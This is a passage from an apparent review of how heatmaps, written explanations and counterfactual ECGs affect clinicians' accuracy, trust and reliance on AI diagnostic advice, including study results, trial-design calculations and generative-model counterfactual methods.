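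The explanations in the Siena experiment were written text, which may influence readers more than a heatmap does. *Fool Me Once?* compared the two and found that text led to severe overreliance, although it could help when combined with a heatmap. The Siena explanations also always came after the advice, so the experiment measured whether people revised a diagnosis they had already given. A clinician using a product may see the prediction and the heatmap together.

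The same paper includes an experiment with heatmaps, but on knee MRI scans. Twelve radiologists read 240 scans with a simulated AI that was 80% accurate. For half the scans, they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap.

| Radiologists | Alone | Human-first, advice | Human-first, advice and heatmap | AI-first, advice | AI-first, advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less expert | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
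| More expert | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |

In the human-first condition, the heatmap cancelled the benefit of the advice, but with so few radiologists, none of the differences between individual conditions was statistically significant. However, the share standing firm was significantly lower with heatmaps, as it had been with written explanations for ECGs. It isn't clear what the heatmaps explained, because Grad-CAM needs a trained network and the advice was simulated. The paper doesn't identify the network that produced the heatmaps or report whether its output matched the advice.

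### Marking the place or naming the diagnosis

*Tell Me or Show Me?* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 physicians at University Hospital Würzburg with an average of 3.9 years of experience. Each physician diagnosed nine ECGs: three with no support, three with the relevant segments marked in colour and three with a written diagnosis. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers told the physicians that a very good but imperfect algorithm had produced the support, but people had prepared the markings and all of the support was correct.

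| | ECG alone | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |

Only the written diagnosis gave a significant improvement over the ECG alone. The 10-point gain from the markings is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +25 points (calculated from the reported p-value). The markings may have had no effect or may have helped as much as the written diagnosis.

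The eye-tracking results suggest that the physicians' main difficulty was interpreting the waves rather than finding them. The markings drew their eyes to the right places, but those who spent more time looking there were no more accurate. The written diagnosis raised accuracy without changing how much time they spent on the relevant segments. A doctor who sees a raised ST segment may still not know whether it means infarction or something harmless, and a heatmap doesn't show which.

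Many participants also said the markings were distracting and hard to ignore. Some felt biased towards the marked segments or had trouble following their usual routine for reading an ECG. This could be a serious problem if the markings were in the wrong place, but the study didn't test that.

The physicians scored only 80% even when they were shown the correct diagnosis. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have rejected it because they couldn't find the ECG segments that supported it. If so, showing the diagnosis and the markings together should help.

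OwnYourAI's *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a preregistered test of this combination with 58 physicians. The support appeared either immediately or after the physician had looked at the ECG alone.

| Support | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 85 seconds |
| Diagnosis, shown immediately | 75% | 86 seconds |
| Diagnosis and markings, shown immediately | 76% | 101 seconds |
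| Diagnosis, shown after a first look | 70% | 57 seconds |
| Diagnosis and markings, shown after a first look | 78% | 65 seconds |

Markings added 1 point to accuracy when the support appeared immediately and 8 points when it appeared after readers had looked at the ECG alone. Readers took longer with markings in both cases. Unlike in the Siena study, looking at the ECG alone first did not clearly reduce accuracy. These figures are provisional because they come from a company's summary of another team's paper, and the summary doesn't report whether the differences were significant.

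The support in this experiment was also always correct, so physicians did best by accepting it every time. Any feature that made them less critical would have looked like an improvement. Neither experiment can show whether markings help people reject wrong advice.

The human markings were also better than real heatmaps are likely to be. In the study by Dobiczek and colleagues, heatmaps overlapped only modestly with experts' markings, even after the researchers had tuned the heatmaps on the same cases. Human markings therefore show roughly how much a heatmap could help if it always highlighted what an expert would. A typical heatmap may not help at all if even these markings bring only a small gain.

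### Experiments with real models

*Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (Tang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations from a working model, ZETA, which compares an ECG with short written observations for and against a diagnosis, such as a PR interval longer or shorter than 200 ms. Two physicians read 48 ECGs alongside these observations, but without the model's final score, and decided whether a particular rhythm was present. They were right 86.2% of the time when the model was right and 87.3% when it was wrong, whereas the model alone scored 71.6%.

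The physicians never read ECGs without the explanations, so they might have scored just as well on their own, even though they appeared to use the explanations without being misled. They also had no prediction to accept or reject.

The published figures also seem inconsistent. Half of the ECGs showed the rhythm in question, and the physicians' reported overall specificity, the share of ECGs without the rhythm in which they correctly ruled it out, was 58.7%. Even if they had recognised every ECG with the rhythm, their accuracy could not have been above about 79%, yet the paper reports 86.5%. At least one of these measures must be wrong or have an unusual definition.

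*Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) measured the effect of predictions only. Six cardiologists read ECGs without assistance and then with the model's probability and diagnosis. Their unassisted accuracy averaged 64.6%, compared with 82.9% for the model, and their performance improved with the model's output. The paper also reports saliency results for the model, but the cardiologists were not given these. A group that also saw the heatmaps would have shown whether they added anything to the prediction.

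Researchers in other specialties have compared clinicians' accuracy with and without explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. When people changed their decisions because of the explanations, 31% of the changes were incorrect.

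The heatmaps seem to have rarely changed a decision. If 31% of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one and the other 69% did the reverse, every 100 changes added a net 38 right answers. A gain of 0.8 points would then mean that the neurosurgeons changed only about 2% of their diagnoses. The heatmaps may have affected their confidence more often.

### The registered trial of Grad-CAM for infarction

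*Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025) is a registered trial that makes the missing comparison for ECGs (American Economic Association trial registry, AEARCTR-0016742). Physicians and medical students first classify a set of ECGs as infarction or normal without support. The researchers then randomly assign them to two groups for a second set. One group sees the AI's probability of infarction, and the other sees the same probability with Grad-CAM highlights.

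Bauer planned for about 130 participants and expected to finish in December 2025. A year later, no results seem to be available.

The comparison between the two groups is sound because the heatmap is the only planned difference between them. Comparing each participant's first and second rounds gives weaker evidence of the AI's effect, since people may improve with practice or get tired.

The trial has two primary outcomes. The first is accuracy. The second is how closely participants follow the AI, measured as the difference between the AI's probability and their own:

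distance from the AI = |AI's probability − participant's probability|

If the AI gives 90% and a physician gives 80%, the distance is 10 points whether or not the patient has an infarction. A smaller distance in the heatmap group would show that heatmaps make people follow the AI more closely, which would be harmful when the AI is wrong. The researchers should therefore report the distance separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

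In the heatmap group, the trial also measures how many of the leads participants choose are ones the heatmap highlights. This measure is meaningful only if the network's design lets Grad-CAM distinguish between leads. Even then, agreement is hard to interpret because participants may copy the highlighted leads.

The public registration doesn't give the number of AI predictions that will be wrong or the smallest effect the trial could detect. With 50 people per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.6 points, assuming that individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. Adjusting for first-round performance would let it detect somewhat smaller differences. The neurosurgeons gained 0.8 points from heatmaps. If the effect for ECGs is that small, the trial will probably miss it, so a finding of no significant difference would not show that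 heatmaps have no effect.

### A study that would answer the question

Bhardwaj and colleagues call for randomised reader studies, in which clinicians interpret test cases with the AI's prediction alone or with an explanation as well. They want these studies to measure accuracy, how well confidence matches accuracy, and how often clinicians override the AI's errors. An adequate study would need at least four groups:

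| Group | What comparing it with the previous group would show |
|---|---|
| ECG alone | – |
| ECG and prediction | The effect of the advice |
| ECG, prediction and a heatmap from a network with random weights | The effect of adding colour that contains nothing the model has learned |
| ECG, prediction and the model's real heatmap | The effect of the information in the heatmap |

The random heatmap shown to the third group acts as a placebo. If readers do equally well with the real heatmap and the random one, any benefit comes from having colour on the ECG, perhaps because it makes people look more carefully. If both heatmaps also make readers more likely to accept wrong predictions, readers are being swayed by the colour even though it gives them no reason to agree.

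The predictions and heatmaps should come from the same trained network. Researchers should use faithfulness tests to choose the heatmap method before the study begins. They should also select ECGs without looking at the heatmaps, because picking those with unusually clear heatmaps would make the method look better than it is. Each ECG should appear equally often in every group so differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison.

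The reference diagnosis should come from something other than the ECG, such as coronary imaging for a blocked artery. Otherwise, when a reader disagrees with the reference, the reference may be wrong.

The study also needs enough wrong predictions. Suppose that readers who see the prediction alone reach the right diagnosis in 70% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 60% with heatmaps. The usual formula for the number of readings in each group is

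n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.7, p₂ is 0.6, and the constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This gives about 353 readings of wrongly predicted ECGs per group, or about seven for each of 50 readers. The formula assumes that all readings are independent, but readings by the same person or of the same ECG tend to be similar. If this doubles the number required, each reader needs about 14 wrong predictions. With a model that is wrong on a quarter of the test cases, that means 56 ECGs per reader, which would take about an hour and a half at 100 seconds each.

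A good model makes few mistakes in practice, so researchers testing whether explanations help readers reject wrong advice would have to include extra cases that the model gets wrong. They should report readers' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, because the overall average depends on how many of each the study includes. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% with correct AI advice and fell by 7% with incorrect advice. At those rates, overall accuracy would not change if the advice were right 70% of the time, and would rise by about 2.5% if it were right 95% of the time.

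Readers who notice many extra mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. Researchers could give some readers a set with many errors and others a set with few, then check whether the heatmap has the same effect in both groups. They should also avoid starting with a run of correct advice, as in Siena, unless they want to study how people behave once they trust a system.

The study should also test the timing of the support. Asking for a diagnosis first makes it possible to measure the share of readers who keep their answer despite wrong advice, but it may also make them cling to that answer. The study could therefore randomly assign half of each group to see the support immediately and the other half to diagnose the ECG first. For readers who see the support immediately, the main measure of how well they reject wrong advice would be their accuracy on ECGs the AI got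 wrong. Those in the group without support would get a second look at the ECG, so that the effect of looking twice isn't mistaken for an effect of the AI.

The results may also differ between conditions that doctors can check on the ECG, such as infarction, and those they can't, such as a low ejection fraction. For a low ejection fraction, a heatmap might help readers reject a false alarm mainly when it highlights electrical noise. A study of such a model should therefore include some mistakes caused by noise and analyse them separately.

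## Do explanations raise confidence that the model has not earned?

Explanations sometimes raise confidence that the model has not earned, although the direct evidence for ECGs comes from a single experiment. Readers in that experiment rated right and wrong explanations about equally, and those who liked the explanations most ended with the most trust in the AI. Studies in other specialties suggest that the effect depends on the reader and the form of the explanation. In the largest of these studies, fluent text swayed lay people more than heatmaps did.

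### Trust that follows the model's accuracy

Trust in a model is warranted if it rises when the model is right and falls when it is wrong. It isn't enough for average trust to match the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80% of ECGs, and after each prediction a doctor estimates the chance that it is right. Without heatmaps, the doctor's estimates average 70% for the right predictions and 50% for the wrong ones, or 66% overall. With heatmaps, they average 80% and 70%, or 78% overall. The overall average now nearly matches the model's accuracy, but the gap between right and wrong predictions has shrunk from 20 points to 10, so the doctor has become worse at recognising which predictions to reject.

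Researchers in this area also measure several different things. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how much the model changes what a person does. Doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses is separate from both, because it can rise even when they ignore the model.

Many studies measure only whether explanations raise trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. In one web-based experiment with pathologists, 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, but such answers can't show whether the extra trust was warranted.

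### How an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation looks like evidence for the model's output. Adding a coloured ST segment to "Infarction, 87%" makes it seem as if a colleague were pointing at the tracing. A colleague usually points because there is something to see, but a heatmap scaled to its own highest score contains deep red on every ECG. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that we understand a black box better once we have heard reasons constructed after the fact.

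A heatmap can also draw a doctor's attention to a normal finding that seems to support the model. For example, slight ST elevation in leads V2 and V3 is common in healthy young men. A doctor who looks at those leads because the heatmap highlights them may count slight elevation as confirmation, even though it would be there regardless of what the model computed.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, describe a similar case with written explanations. A model mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and a language model then justified the diagnosis partly by saying that one half of the mole did not match the other. In this study, the language model rarely invented signs and more often cited ambiguous ones that were only partly present.

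An explanation is easier to accept than to test. To find out whether the ST segment affected the model's prediction, the doctor would have to flatten it in the recording and run the model again, which is rarely possible at the bedside. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

### What the Siena ECG readers trusted

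*Painting the Black Box White* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) examined trust using data from the Siena experiment, which involved 44 ECG readers and a simulated AI. It is a second analysis of those data, so it can't count as a replication.

The readers rated their trust in AI for ECG reading before the first case and after the last. They also rated each written explanation for comprehensibility, appropriateness and utility. These three ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one score for perceived quality.

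Trust rose significantly in novices (p = 0.004) but not in experts (p = 0.407), and the novices also rated the explanations more highly. The novices may have been gullible, but we would also expect roughly this pattern if trust was warranted, because the AI was far more accurate than unaided novices and only slightly more accurate than unaided experts.

Readers' ratings of the explanations' quality had a rank correlation of 0.71 with their final trust but only 0.27 with their initial trust, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that explanations influence trust, and that readers did not simply rate them highly because they already trusted AI. That is plausible, but readers who found the AI's diagnoses helpful may have rated the explanations highly for that reason. Every reader received explanations, so the experiment can't separate the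 effect of the explanations on trust from that of the diagnoses, as Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge.

More worryingly, readers rated wrong explanations about as highly as right ones (a very small difference, p = 0.791). Their ratings also hardly depended on whether the AI's diagnosis was right. A cardiologist wrote even the wrong explanations, so they presumably used the right clinical terms.

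However, the difficulty of the ECGs may have hidden a real preference for correct explanations. All five easy cases had correct explanations, while eight of the 15 harder ones had faulty explanations. If readers found explanations more useful on hard ECGs, whether or not they were correct, the faulty ones would have received higher ratings.

Readers distinguished correct from incorrect AI output better in their decisions than in their ratings. After seeing an explanation, they changed their diagnosis significantly more often when the AI's diagnosis was right than when it was wrong, and most often when the explanation was right too. This is somewhat reassuring, but the first analysis found that explanations also made readers more likely to give up a correct diagnosis.

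The experiment can't show whether trust was warranted case by case. The researchers asked about trust only twice and never recorded how confident readers were in each diagnosis. To meet the definition, trust would have to be lower for the six ECGs that the AI got wrong, and the researchers didn't measure it for those ECGs.

### Chest X-rays with advice that was always right

Researchers have run larger experiments in other specialties. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested 222 physicians from radiology, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each received a diagnosis with every chest X-ray, with or without a mark on the image showing where the abnormality was. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. The analysis covered six cases.

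| Effect of adding the mark | Internal and emergency medicine | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | +5.7 points (p = 0.042) | +3.4 points (p = 0.120) |
| Rated quality of the advice (1 to 7) | +0.24 (p = 0.011) | +0.11 (p = 0.195) |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 7) | No significant change | No significant change |

The marks made the non-radiologists more accurate without clearly making them more confident, which is the opposite of false reassurance. But the advice was correct in every case, so the experiment could not test whether readers would reject wrong advice, which warranted trust also requires.

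The label had a larger effect on confidence than the marks did. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident when they believed the advice came from an AI (p < 0.0001), although its content was the same. Their accuracy was about 3 points higher with that label, but not significantly so, and it isn't clear whether the extra confidence was justified.

### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues included wrong predictions as well as right ones. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this three times, at least a day apart, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the network had matched to similar parts of the new one, with heatmaps marking the places.

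| | Alone | With the estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |

When the researchers added the explanation, only confidence changed significantly (p = 0.014), while error, trust and agreement with the model did not. At first sight, this is a clear case of unearned confidence.

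But the rise was only 0.06 points, and the clinicians were seeing the images for the third time, which may have made them more confident anyway. A small change in confidence was also much easier to detect than a small change in trust. The researchers reported a p-value far below 0.001 for the earlier rise from 3.18 to 3.33, but with ten people their test can't give a value below about 0.002. They must have treated the 650 individual confidence ratings as separate observations, whereas each question about trust had only ten answers per stage.

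To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The weight measures how far a person moved toward the model's estimate, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it. If a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks, the model estimates 24 and the sonographer changes to 23, the weight is (20 − 23)/(20 − 24), or 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant change.

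The researchers also classified each decision by whether the model had been closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. If it had been closer, moving towards the model counted as appropriate reliance and not moving counted as under-reliance. Moving towards the model when it had not been closer counted as over-reliance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but the increase was not statistically significant. With explanations, under-reliance was roughly twice as common as over-reliance.

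Explanations can also undermine trust that a model has earned. The model's average error was 9.4 days, far lower than the clinicians'. Yet one participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", stopped looking at its predictions and became 4.4 days less accurate. Others complained that the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the scan. The two physicians who lost confidence in the network that predicted sex from ECGs had a similar experience, though that network was weaker.

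Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, error fell by 7.1 days for two participants and rose by more than 4 days for two others. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between rated helpfulness and the change in error). The answers participants gave beforehand, including those on experience and opinions about AI, did not predict who would benefit.

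### Lay people and doctors judging skin disease

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, and its figures here come from a preprint. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* dates the final version in *Nature Medicine* to 4 August 2026. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction and its confidence either alone or with one of three additions: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or text from a language model.

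In the first experiment, 623 lay people decided whether moles were melanoma or harmless. The AI was right on ten of each person's 12 images. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the average hides what happened when the AI was wrong:

| Support | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
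| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The kinds of support that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations simply made people follow the AI more often. The heatmap barely differed from the prediction alone, while the text clearly helped when the AI was right and did clear harm when it was wrong.

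Text explanations still gave the highest average accuracy because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by another 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Text was also the most misleading type of explanation, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

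When the AI was wrong, text explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy (p < 0.001). Zewe adds in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people were more confident in their wrong answers with the text, and that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and AI support raised that by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most and the text least, though these two did not differ significantly. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

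That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so wrong advice could not have lowered it by much even if they had followed it every time. Lay people started near 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of students than physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only on images where the AI was right. But people who ignore the AI and can't diagnose the remaining images also count as deferential. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, so someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each of those images correctly would miss all of them about 70 to 80% of the time. The difference between students and physicians may reflect knowledge of skin disease as much as resistance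 to bad advice.

The physicians' confidence rose significantly with the heatmap (by about 3 points out of 100) and with the text (by 3.5 points), but not with the prediction alone or with similar images. The extra confidence did not come with extra accuracy, since accuracy improved most with the prediction alone. But accuracy rose by far more than 3 points with every kind of support, so the small rise in confidence does not by itself show that the physicians were overconfident.

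Text also seems to have improved the physicians' calibration. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without any AI. The benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas the other kinds of support weakened the correlation. These correlations seem to rest on only a few dozen data points, far fewer than the number of diagnoses, so they probably compare physicians with one another. If so, they show that more accurate physicians tended to be more confident, not that each physician was more confident in the cases they diagnosed correctly.

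### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer medicine a false hope. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), a reply to them, summarises their central argument that explanations can be useful for studying how a model behaves in general, but not for deciding whether to believe a single prediction. Users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense in a particular case, so they fall back on unsupported intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want developers to put their effort into thorough internal and external validation.

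Cinà and colleagues accept that the risk is real but say that it mainly concerns data such as images, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, we don't know whether the model recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. An entry in a patient's record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction.

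By Cinà and colleagues' own reasoning, heatmaps on ECGs are open to the criticism, because a voltage sample in an ECG is much closer to a pixel than to a glucose level. An explanation that names a PR interval of 230 ms avoids this criticism, provided that the model really uses that interval.

They also reply that developers should validate every model, and that explanations can help them discard an implausible one before an expensive trial. Users misinterpret explanations, but researchers also misinterpret p-values, and the usual remedy is to train researchers rather than abandon p-values.

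The case for developers is the better supported of these replies. Developers can alter the ECG, retrain the network and look at thousands of heatmaps together, as Pahde and colleagues did when they traced false diagnoses of hypertrophy to an artefact they had planted. But a developer who discards a model because of one odd heatmap may be trusting a faulty attribution method.

For individual predictions, the best evidence for Ghassemi and colleagues' view comes from the lay people in the skin study. The Siena readers' equal ratings for right and wrong explanations also support it, subject to the caveat about difficulty. The strongest evidence on the other side is the X-ray experiment, where marks helped non-radiologists, but only when the advice was correct. The physicians' better calibration with text also favours explanations, though the data are limited. Marzyeh Ghassemi is an author of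 both the X-ray and skin studies, so the evidence doesn't divide neatly between supporters and opponents.

Training is the least tested remedy. Participants in the ultrasound study received written instructions and demonstration videos on interpreting the explanations, but several still found the explanations confusing.

### Reading an ECG in a hurry

None of these experiments reproduced the pressure of an emergency department, so their results can only suggest what would happen there. Time pressure should make the third mechanism above worse, because checking an explanation takes longer than accepting it. But it might also make heatmaps harmless, if busy doctors look only at the diagnosis.

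According to Xu, whom Zewe quotes, a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. If this is right, protection against unearned confidence depends on having an independent opinion about the case. A cardiologist has one about a suspected infarction, but a tired junior doctor may not. Nobody can reliably read a low ejection fraction from an ECG, so on that question the cardiologist is in much the same position as a lay person looking at a mole.

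It also matters whether doctors see the AI's answer before or after forming their own opinion. ECG machines commonly print their interpretation on the tracing, so a doctor in a hurry sees it first. In the skin study, showing the AI's answer first increased the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points among those who received text. However, that measure has the weakness described above, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. In the Siena study, trust rose significantly only among readers who had first diagnosed each ECG alone. They could compare the AI's answers with their own, so they had at least some basis for trusting it more.

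A doctor with only a few seconds may find it more useful to know when the model fails. Cabitza and colleagues suggest showing the probability that the system is right and how closely the case resembles those it was trained on. For an ECG, this might be a warning that the model is often wrong in patients with a pacemaker. Such a warning could lower trust when the model is likely to be wrong, which a heatmap can do only if the doctor recognises that it highlights the wrong place. One participant in the ultrasound study said that proof of the algorithm's accuracy would be "as much explanation as I need".

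## Does showing a changed ECG explain a prediction better?

A changed ECG can show things a heatmap can't, such as whether a longer PR interval raises or lowers a model's output. Researchers have generated changed ECGs for several models, and the changes mostly match textbook signs. It is less clear whether the changes reflect the model or the software that drew them. The studies below don't measure whether clinicians diagnose better with changed ECGs than with heatmaps.

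### What a heatmap leaves out

The scale on which Arends and colleagues put heatmaps at level 1 has six levels in all:

| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A prediction only | "Atrial fibrillation: 97%" |
| 1 | A location | Colour over the P-wave region in V1 |
| 2 | The effect of a change | Shortening the PR interval raises confidence in normal rhythm |
| 3 | A named feature | ST elevation in V2 |
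| 4 | A reason | ST elevation in the inferior leads with opposite changes elsewhere suggests infarction |
| 5 | An expert's account | The same finding, combined with the patient's history and the likely course |

Arends and colleagues think counterfactual explanations might help reach levels 2 and 3. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the same ECG that would have received a different prediction. They didn't test any, so this view is their interpretation of other people's work.

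The levels rank explanations by what they contain, not by whether they are true. If a network had based a prediction on electrical noise, a language model could still write a fluent level 5 explanation for it, but a correct level 2 explanation would be more useful.

Heatmaps also score each point separately, but many diagnoses depend on combinations of features. Arends and colleagues point out, for example, that ST elevation in V2 and V3 becomes suspicious when it appears with Q waves or opposite changes in other leads. A changed ECG can show several such changes at once.

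### A search with two goals

To find a counterfactual, the computer looks for an ECG x′ that gets the desired prediction and stays close to the original x. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes this as a single quantity to minimise, which can be written as

C(x′) = [f(x′) − target]² + λ · distance(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model's output f(x′) is near the target. The second grows with the size of the change, and the developers choose the weight λ.

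First-degree AV block makes a simple example because it depends on one measurement. Suppose a patient's PR interval is 160 ms and a model's probability of block is 1/(1 + e^(−(PR − 200)/10)). We slide the P wave earlier, leave everything else alone and ask for a probability of 1. If we measure distance as the square of the change in units of 10 ms, and set λ to 0.01, the search compares these totals:

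| PR interval | Model's probability of block | Prediction term | Distance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 ms | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 180 ms | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 200 ms | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 210 ms | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 220 ms | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 240 ms | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The search returns an ECG with a PR interval of about 210 ms, but this value depends on λ. If λ were 0.05, the best total would be at a PR interval below 170 ms, where the model still predicts no block.

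The whole series is therefore more informative than the single answer, because it shows that this model's prediction changes at a PR interval of 200 ms, the textbook limit. If another model's prediction changed at 170 ms, a cardiologist would see at once that something was wrong. A heatmap, however, could colour the PR interval identically for both models.

### Why the search needs a generator

In the example, we let the computer alter the ECG only by moving the P wave. If it can alter all 60,000 voltages freely, it can usually get a different prediction with a smaller change to the ECG.

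Suppose that changing any one voltage sample by 1 millivolt would change the model's score z by 0.01, and that these effects add up. Shifting all 60,000 samples by 0.01 millivolts, each in the direction that raises the score, then raises z by 60,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 6. This could take z from −3 to +3, and the probability from 5% to 95%. On a printed ECG, each shift would be a tenth of a millimetre, which is too small to see.

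To get the same result from one P wave, the computer would have to alter about 480 samples (80 ms in twelve leads) by 1.25 millivolts each. The squared changes would add up to 750, compared with 6 for the invisible version. A search that minimises squared distance would therefore choose the invisible version, which is mathematically correct but useless to a doctor.

*MiMICRI*, a framework for explaining models of heart images, requires a counterfactual to be plausible as well as minimal. Researchers usually keep a counterfactual ECG plausible by searching only among ECGs that a generative model can produce. Such a model learns from many real recordings, and if it has learned well, almost everything it produces looks like an ECG.

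### FactorECG: a heartbeat in 21 numbers

A variational autoencoder is a type of generative model made up of two networks. An encoder compresses each ECG into a few numbers, called factors, and a decoder redraws the ECG from them. Training rewards accurate redrawing and encourages the factors to vary independently.

Wouters, van de Leur and colleagues (2023), in *Electrocardiogram-based deep learning improves outcome prediction following cardiac resynchronization therapy*, used FactorECG, an autoencoder trained on 1,144,331 median beats from 251,473 patients in Utrecht. It has 32 factors, 21 of which carry significant information. To see what a factor does, the researchers vary it from −3 to +3 standard deviations while holding the others constant, and look at the ECG the decoder produces.

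The study concerned a heart failure treatment in which a pacemaker makes the ventricles contract together. The researchers entered the 21 factors of 1,306 patients into a standard survival model to predict death, a heart transplant or an implanted heart pump. The model's c-statistic, a measure similar to AUROC for survival data, was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for QRS area, an existing computer measurement, and 0.57 for the European guideline criteria. For predicting whether the heart would shrink after treatment, FactorECG (0.69) was no better than QRS area (0.70).

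Inverted T waves, a faster heart rate, a longer PR interval and a broader P wave were all associated with a worse outcome. The display can also explain a single patient's result. One patient had a typical left bundle branch block and responded well to the pacemaker, but died within three years. The model had predicted a high risk because of factors that represented a fast rate, a long PR interval with a broad P wave, and a shift in the heart's electrical axis.

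The survival model takes the factors as its inputs, so they aren't an explanation added afterwards. But the encoder is still a neural network, and a factor may not correspond to a single clinical feature. Factor 15 lengthens the PR interval and broadens the P wave together, so changing it can't show which one matters. Factor 10 represents heart rate, even though a median beat doesn't include the time between beats. It presumably tracks the rate through accompanying changes, such as a shorter QT interval. The study didn't test the display on clinicians.

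### Asking for a chosen probability

FactorECG's pictures show how each factor changes an average ECG. To explain a separate model's result for one patient, the computer has to find the right combination of factors for that patient.

Vessies, Vadgama and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable ECG classification via a query-based latent space traversal (qLST)*, trained a small network to do this. It receives the factors of an ECG and a requested probability q, and returns a change to each factor. The decoder draws the new ECG, and the model under study classifies it. During training, the small network minimises

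L = BCE(q, p′) + α · MSE(x̂, x′), with α = 25 · (1 − |p − q|)

BCE measures the mismatch between the requested probability q and the new output p′. MSE is the average squared difference between the new ECG x′ and the decoder's unaltered copy x̂. The weight α decreases as q gets further from the original output p. If p is 0.05, α is 23.75 for a q of 0, which keeps the ECG almost the same, and 1.25 for a q of 1, which allows large changes.

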